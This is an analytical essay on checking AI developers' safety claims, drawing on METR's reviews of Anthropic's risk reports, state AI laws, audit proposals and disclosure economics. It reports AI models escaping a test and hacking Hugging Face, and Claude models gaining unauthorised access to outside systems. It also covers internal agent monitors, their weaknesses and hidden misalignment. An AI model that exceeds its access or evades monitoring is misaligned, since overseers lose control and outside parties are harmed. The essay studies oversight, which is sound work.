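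The Midas Project made this complaint without access to the models by comparing a promise with later reports, much as the COMPare team compared trial registries with papers. The same method could not have shown whether a published tier was correct. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

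New York's requirements are similar, but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance and can make rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law authorises fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The value of this monitoring will depend largely on whether the office checks the claims in the documents it receives or only confirms that they have arrived.

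From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, auditors must assess whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. Developers must publish a summary. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the audit requirement a significant change from self-reported compliance.

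An Illinois auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test promised in its framework. But the company writes the framework, so the auditor could also confirm that it had carried out a weak test as promised. An auditor might rerun a test or examine its logs, depending on how deeply the audit goes into the results.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on confidential disclosure. Companies that sign it agree to send a detailed model report to the EU's AI Office and, in some cases, to publish a summary. They also agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, so it can check claims that the public can't, but it has no duty to verify every report.

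AI companies have also promised, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors. If these auditors examine only a company's internal controls, they may not check whether its model reports are accurate.

### When completeness looks like safety

As more people grade these documents, developers may start to advertise their grades. Reuel and colleagues worry that their own tool could be used for this kind of "safetywashing", with developers presenting a high completeness score as evidence that a test was good, when it measures only how well the test was documented. To discourage this, they give no letter grades or pass marks, but they admit that they cannot fully prevent it.

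Their own data show how little a completeness score can mean. The tool had results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on 118 benchmarks. Another program had already generated descriptions of 64 of these benchmarks from public sources. The results on those 64 scored 93% for completeness, while the results on the other 54 scored 11%. Most of that difference probably reflects whether a benchmark had an automatic description, which has no bearing on how carefully anyone tested GPT-5.

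STREAM's scores are harder to raise in this way because a person has to judge each answer. But a developer that fully described an easy test could still score higher than one that briefly described a demanding test. Anyone who read only the scores would then put more trust in the developer with the easier test.

McCaslin and colleagues defend a reporting standard partly by citing industries that misled the public about safety, but some of their examples support it better than others. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx, and a requirement to report specific results might have made this easier to notice. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests themselves, so even a complete report would have contained false results, and only independent tests of the cars could have uncovered the fraud.

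Their practical arguments are better. Several teams often contribute to a model report under severe time pressure, and a list of required items makes them less likely to forget something important. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. A common standard also helps outsiders ask for specific information. A developer can easily brush off a request to be more transparent, but if it is asked how many times it ran a test, it has to give a number or visibly decline.

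## What have outside reviewers found behind AI developers' reports?

A few developers have let outsiders read unpublished material. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its October review. For the November review, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted a great deal.

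### A blank answer counted as a "no"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models through Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about the use of the model. METR reviewed this argument in May, with access to unpublished Anthropic material and some non-public information from an earlier review.

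METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". Someone who sees only the totals can't spot this kind of mistake.

Counting one blank answer as a no barely changes the statistics. Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher. Nine say no, one skips the question, and the company reports ten noes. With ten noes, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that at most 26% of all staff would answer yes (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). With nine, the limit is 28%. Ten people are too few to show much either way, though the blank would matter more if the person who skipped the question had doubts.

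METR had more serious objections to what Anthropic inferred from the survey. It criticised the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the overall argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research alone.

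METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right, but its report alone didn't give readers a good reason to believe it.

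The miscount looks like an honest error, and the larger fault was weak inference. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and updated its review to account for the planned changes. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

### An incident that the first search missed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions, all from runs where Anthropic thought the models might have had internet access.

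In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. These transcripts also involved internet access, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic published the correction in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic caught the mistake itself, but only because it was preparing files for someone else. Researchers who must submit their code to a conference may likewise notice what is missing before an auditor does.

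Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The new method found the four cases Anthropic already knew about, which is reassuring. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weaker evidence that the method would catch a different kind of incident. An outside reviewer could test the method's first stage by reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts it set aside.

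This was another honest error, and Anthropic corrected it publicly. It also shows a limit of outside review. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model. Even the full report could not have revealed the incident, because Anthropic did not identify it until August.

### Examples that the public did not see

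Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Its long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, relies on eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. The safeguards include automated systems that monitor how models behave inside the company.

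Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions the same.

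The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models, so their conclusion may not hold for the next model, which may be more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

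They had also read examples withheld from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report therefore saw one of the main safeguards too favourably, and could not have discovered this from the text.

Withholding this evidence resembles selectively omitting an unfavourable trial outcome, but it does not prove that Anthropic intended to make itself look better. Secrecy could be justified if a detailed account of how monitoring fails would help a person or a model evade it. But a company can keep the details private and still warn readers that the omitted details make its monitoring look worse.

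The public learned about the problem because Anthropic let the review appear unaltered. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but published reviews are weaker evidence when developers can veto them, because readers might never know if a developer blocked an unfavourable one.

Anthropic also had its own model check the draft of the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to find anything the draft got wrong, left out or redacted without good reason. Claude finished in 24 minutes and began its review by noting its conflict of interest. It had access to far more material than METR's reviewers, who had only the report, but it was not an independent reviewer.

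### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Another section of the August report covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two.

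The number matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will consider the threshold met when two conditions hold. Its models' capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase.

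METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public sentence might have assumed 1.3 or 1.5 and concluded that the threshold was not close.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. It is better described as a fairly mild case of selective emphasis. An estimate of 1.97, like a p-value of 0.06, falls on one side of a threshold but isn't meaningfully different from a number just on the other side.

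In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. In a filing for its stock market listing that autumn, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in these reviews, believes Anthropic had already met it.

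### The November redactions

METR based that review on a much larger investigation into how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including the computing power used in training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

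For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual information requests and redact anything non-public from the published report. In return, METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing information. METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

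METR could still publish its main conclusion. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

Readers could examine only part of the case for this. In a published analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, many of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

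A cautious reader could conclude from the published numbers alone either that progress had hardly accelerated or that it had nearly tripled in speed. METR settled on a speedup of about two times, partly because of evidence it could not show. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Cotra notes that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI.

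Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the confidential details could "accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This reason is plausible, because publishing a method for advancing AI faster could do harm if AI is already advancing dangerously fast. But the same details are also valuable trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or for profit. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

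They are relying on METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Another competent team might have reached 1.5 from the same data.

This case also involves withheld evidence, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers of the trials in COMPare had no such table and had to find the missing outcomes themselves.

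Bot Mutiny describes another gap that no redaction table could fill, because the reviewer doesn't have the missing information either. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR depends on the companies it reviews, which is another reason for caution. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, but it criticised them anyway, which is some evidence of independence.

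In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions in Anthropic's report but accepts them as a condition of getting it. He also endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors, so Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions would be a much weaker argument for refusing Congress.

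### Why Anthropic appears so often

Nearly all of these problems are Anthropic's, but that is weak evidence that it reports less honestly than its rivals. METR found them because Anthropic gave it access, and reviewers would find none at a developer that showed them nothing. Similarly, Carlisle found false data mostly in the trials whose patient spreadsheets he could see.

Anthropic also discloses some problems unprompted. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and one of a model that Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour. The Next Web's article on missing bioweapon filters draws on the same Anthropic report. Ranking companies by their number of known failures would penalise this candour.

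Other companies have given outsiders some access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents might act against the companies using them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to METR's posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

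METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Outside review therefore doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. But the November investigation covered how Anthropic improves its models, which a company has more commercial reason to hide.

METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

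### Audit the claims or publish the evidence?

One response is to turn occasional reviews into regular audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They argue that publication alone can't establish trust, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Financial auditors already read a company's private records and publish a conclusion that outsiders rely on.

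Brundage and colleagues propose audits that examine an AI company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Auditors could see training processes, records of decisions and how the company divides its computing power. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

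Several of the proposed rules address weaknesses in METR's arrangements. Standard terms would stop companies from choosing an auditor for its leniency, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Audit findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held. This would suit a judgement of low risk that depends on the limits of current models. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, and warn that audits could otherwise become a checkbox exercise.

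The full audit would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, but the public would still often get a redacted or summarised version. More people with authority over the company would see the evidence, but an independent scientist could be no better off than after METR's November report. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

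Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on them.

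She thinks the greatest need is for far more concrete public evidence about the risk and how companies manage it. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, look for evidence inside the companies and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, which they seldom learn about privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists with no stake in how fast a company moves could join the debate, and readers could judge whether an evaluator had done its job well or been too friendly to the company.

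Cotra acknowledges that some redaction is unavoidable and that METR itself did not publish the prompts or code behind an earlier investigation. The November report, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of her standard. She had not seen the unredacted version, yet she called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Even a strong advocate of public evidence can learn a lot from a conclusion she can't check, at least when she knows and trusts the people who reached it, but most readers don't know METR's staff and have less reason to rely on their conclusions.

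The two proposals differ mainly over what should come first. METR's reviews lend some support to Cotra's order. In May, METR could show that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, because the claim was specific and the right answer was on record. METR could not verify in the same way that the risk was "low", though it agreed for its own reasons. Auditors will face the same difficulty unless developers make more specific claims, as the STREAM standard calls for in tests of dangerous abilities.

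Companies will not publish everything that matters, so waiting for public evidence would leave some questions unanswered indefinitely, such as how Anthropic divides its computing power. An auditor with a guaranteed right to the records could answer that question without publishing anything that would help a competitor train a better model.

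## Which failure would most weaken checks on AI developers' safety claims?

Most people who judge AI developers' safety claims see only the published report, not the records an auditor could request. Suppose the report concludes that a new model can't usefully help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Three failures could make it misleading: spin, selective emphasis or omission, and a false statement. A fourth failure, missing verification, means that nobody catches the other three.

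The damage each failure does depends on whether a careful reader can detect it, whether anyone without access to the model or the records can repair it, and whether it lets developers commit the other failures without getting caught.

| Failure | Can a careful reader detect it from the report alone? | Can someone without access repair it? | Does it make the other failures safe to commit? |
|---|---|---|---|
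| Spin | Usually, if the report includes the results | Yes, by correcting the conclusion | No |
| Selective emphasis or omission | Emphasis sometimes, omission rarely | Partly, by repeating tests on a released model | Slightly, because it gives spin true results to cite |
| False statement | Rarely | Seldom | Partly, because it can hide an omission |
| Missing verification | Often, though not how thorough a check was | Only for claims that public evidence can test | Yes |

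Missing verification would do the most damage, because a developer whose claims are not verified runs little risk in committing any of the other three failures. Selective reporting comes second, false statements third and spin last. The order of selective reporting and false statements is much less certain than the first and last places.

Spin could be ranked first because it can mislead people who read only the conclusion. A legislator's aide or a reporter may read nothing else in a report that runs to hundreds of pages. But anyone who has the results can compare them with the conclusion and publish a correction. METR did this in May, when it wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support the report's conclusion.

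Selective reporting is harder to correct because every sentence in the report can be true. An auditor could confirm each number and still miss a test that the developer left out. To find the omission, she would need a list of every test the developer ran, much as readers of a clinical trial need the registered plan.

Selective reporting ranks above false statements mainly because it is probably more common. It requires only a decision about what to include, whereas a lie requires someone willing to tell it, and logs and colleagues usually contradict it. False statements do the most harm to careful readers, however. Someone who works through the number of runs, the grading rules and the experts' scores has good reason to trust a report that includes them all, and will be badly misled if the developer made them up.

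Without verification, readers can't tell which reports are honest, even though an honest report is still true if nobody checks it.

### What an unchecked claim is worth

Suppose every developer claims that its model lacks a certain dangerous ability, and 90% of these claims are sound. Outsiders then check them all. They never reject a sound claim, and they catch a false one with probability v. The probability that a claim still standing after the checks is sound is

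0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − v)).

With no checks (v = 0), 90% of standing claims are true. If the checks catch half of the false claims, this rises to 95%, and one in 19 standing claims is false. If they catch nine in ten, it rises to 99%, and one in 91 is false.

Without checks, every developer makes the claim, including those with dangerous models. Readers already knew that 90% of models lacked the ability, and after they hear the claim, the chance that a given developer's model lacks it is still 90%.

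Checkers also make mistakes, as the volunteers who tried to reproduce ICML papers did. If checkers wrongly rejected one sound claim in ten, 98.8% of the claims they accepted would still be sound when v is 0.9, almost the same share as before. But they would have falsely accused 9% of all developers, which is a good reason to let developers respond before anyone publishes an accusation.

The calculation probably understates the value of checking, because it assumes developers behave the same way whether or not anyone checks. A developer that expects a check has more reason to test carefully and to drop a claim it can't support.

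A check that only looks thorough may be worse than none. If readers believe that it catches 90% of false claims (v = 0.9) when it catches none (v = 0), they will assume that about 1% of the claims that pass are false, when 10% are.

### Choosing the test that finds nothing

Now suppose that a model does have the dangerous ability. The developer runs five independent versions of a test, and each version reveals the ability 70% of the time. All five will reveal it with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. The chance that at least one shows nothing is therefore

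1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

Suppose a developer runs five versions of a test, each with an independent 30% chance of missing a model's dangerous ability. If the developer publishes only a version that found nothing, it can make the model look safe 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). Committing to one version in advance would reduce this to 30%. If the developer published all five results, readers would see at least one warning 99.8% of the time, because all five versions would miss the ability only 0.2% of the time (0.3^5 ≈ 0.002).

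In the earlier example, 90% of models lack the ability. If those models never set off a false alarm, a clean result on a test that the developer chose in advance raises the probability that a model is safe from 90% to about 97%. A clean result picked from five versions of the test raises it only to 91.5%. Readers who don't know about the other four versions will give the second result far too much weight.

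Versions of the same test tend to share weaknesses and will often miss the same ability, so the chance of at least one clean result would usually be between 30% and 83%.

An AI developer that tests for a dangerous ability hopes to find nothing, and careless work makes that result more likely. In clinical trials, careless work tends to make the hoped-for result less likely. Investigators testing a new drug usually hope to find a difference between two groups, and if they recruit too few patients or use a crude questionnaire, they will probably miss a real benefit.

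Suppose hurried testers give the model poor instructions and too little time, so that a test reveals the ability only 20% of the time. A single test will then find nothing 80% of the time, nearly as often as a developer running five good tests could get at least one clean result. A complete list of tests would show only this one, because nobody has hidden any. Medical trials meant to show that two treatments are equally good have a similar problem, since sloppy work can make different treatments look alike.

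A list of tests is therefore a weaker remedy for AI developers than a registry is for drug trials. Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried, and a claim that they tried hard is very difficult to check without the logs.

### Why silence should give bad news away

Economists have an argument that selective omission should gain nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He may be vague or say nothing, but he can't lie, and he can do no better than give the true number. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because he would have said seven if he had seven. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty.

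Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of evidence about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. If buyers take his motives into account, he discloses everything that matters to their decision.

The same reasoning would apply to ten developers whose models have risks from 1 (safest) to 10. If nobody publishes a figure, the public assumes the average, 5.5, for every model. The developers of models 1 to 5 can look safer by publishing, so they do. The average among the silent ones is now 8, which gives the developers of models 6 and 7 a reason to publish. The developer of model 8 follows, then the developer of model 9. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with the public knowing that the only silent developer has the riskiest model.

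If the argument worked for AI safety, outsiders would hardly need to search for omitted tests, because they could infer the result from a developer's silence. But the argument requires readers who can verify what a developer says and are sceptical about what it leaves out, and neither condition holds well here.

Grossman assumes that the buyer can easily check the seller's statement after the sale, as anyone can count apples at home. He contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A statement that a model's risk is low is closer to the doctor's claim. A year without a disaster would be weak evidence that the risk had been low, and nobody wants to learn from a disaster that it was high. Cotra adds that no company publishes claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

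A warranty can sometimes replace verification. Buyers can't easily judge a car's quality, but they can see when it breaks down, so Grossman argues that a guarantee against breakdowns can take the place of a guarantee of quality. But an AI developer can't offer a believable guarantee against a catastrophe, because it could never pay for the damage.

Milgrom's proof also requires that buyers be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can't verify that statement from an AI developer without a list of its tests. They may not know whether the developer looked for a particular danger. According to *Certification Design with Common Values*, Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers have no information about their goods, sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed. Similarly, a developer that stays silent about an alarming result can look just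 like one that never ran the test.

Readers are also often not sceptical enough about missing information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a developer withheld.

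Even a perfectly sceptical reader has limited time. In a second version of his model, Milgrom let the buyer take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. A reader who sees five results from a developer that ran 50 tests should make the same assumption about the other 45, but she can do so only if she knows about the other tests. The assumption keeps her from being fooled, though she still learns much less than she would from all 50 results.

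*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists further conditions, including that buyers will pay more for better quality. An AI developer's customers may care more about speed and price than about a remote catastrophe whose victims would mostly not be customers. If so, suspicious readers can assume the worst without the developer losing sales.

If developers had to publish every result, they might test less. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that a duty to disclose can discourage a company from looking for problems. For example, a drug company that has to publish every study of side effects might run fewer of them. A better rule would require developers to run certain tests and publish the results, so that none could plead ignorance. That rule could still lead them to neglect dangers the required tests don't cover, since companies may invest in whatever they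 have to disclose and cut back elsewhere.

The argument strengthens the case for ranking missing verification as the most damaging failure. Checks catch some false claims directly and give readers a reason to treat a developer's silence as a bad sign. Without checks, developers can leave information out or be vague with much less risk.

### Repeating tests on released models

Independent researchers, though, can make up for missing verification when a safety claim is about how a model behaves. They can download an open-weight model or pay to use a commercial one, run their own tests and publish the results. If they get a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they have refuted the developer's claim that it won't, without seeing any internal documents.

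Outside testers can refute a developer's claim that a model is safe much more easily than they can confirm it. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the harm a model could do. If testers find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may not have tried hard enough.

Brundage and colleagues also describe practical obstacles to testing. Providers sometimes switch to a weaker version of a model when demand is high, or update it halfway through a test, without telling the testers. Software faults may appear only after hours of running a benchmark, and strict usage limits slow testing further. Even evaluators who get early access usually have a few weeks at most, and often only days.

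Testers of open-weight models avoid some of these problems because they have their own copy. But they still need to know what the developer did, which the documentation often doesn't describe. Chae and colleagues found that the most downloaded models were no better documented than the rest of their sample.

Even the best testers cannot use a released model to find out how well a company monitors its internal agents or what an unreleased model can do. A lack of verification therefore weakens claims about the company itself much more than claims about what a public model can be made to do.

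### Penalties without detection

The law may deter developers from making false statements, even if nobody routinely checks them. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a whistleblower could expose one years later. This is another reason to rank false statements below selective reporting, since a prosecutor can prove a lie more easily than an unfair choice of emphasis.

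But a penalty deters only if somebody might discover the offence. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer covered by the main rules. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000. Damage to the company's reputation could cost it far more, but only if someone found out.

The White House accord is even weaker. It has no penalties and leaves the companies to police themselves, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

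An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that severe penalties can achieve little when nobody checks. Since 1996, certain polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm, which they choose and pay. On paper, an auditor who files an inaccurate report can lose its licence, and a factory that submits no report can lose its water and electricity. The regulator did punish factories, and in the year before the experiment it cut off the utilities of about one in ten of those studied.

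*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these audits with measurements that independent engineers took at the same places soon afterwards. Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

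Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Many had probably not taken all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000.

### Auditors who don't depend on the client

Duflo and colleagues then worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in 473 factories over two years. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

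False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Firms that audited factories under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest improved most.

The new system did not end false reporting. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For instance, a higher fee without the repeat measurements might have paid auditors more for the same false reports.

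The usual system in Gujarat resembles what the AI companies have agreed to. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six of them will hire external safety auditors by December 31. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have a similar reason to be lenient. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors, which is a good question even though her firm sells AI audits.

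AI companies' auditors have some advantages over financial auditors. There will be fewer of them, they will work under far more public attention, and one that approved a dangerous model could ruin its reputation. But large accounting firms had reputations to lose too, and Brundage and colleagues conclude from past scandals that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Changing how auditors are paid would not make them fully independent, because even a reviewer that takes no money, such as METR, needs the company's permission to return.

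Hiring auditors therefore doesn't by itself remove the failure ranked first. Even with auditors, v could stay close to zero while readers assume it is high. Something similar happened in Gujarat, except that the regulator there had stopped believing the reports.

A version of the Gujarat reform could work for AI. A public body could assign the auditors, pay them from a fund that all the developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of their checks. However, the engineers in Gujarat could repeat a check by putting a probe in the same chimney and reading the number. A second team could similarly check a claim about how many attempts a model had at each question by counting them in the logs, but it has no instrument for measuring whether a risk is "low".
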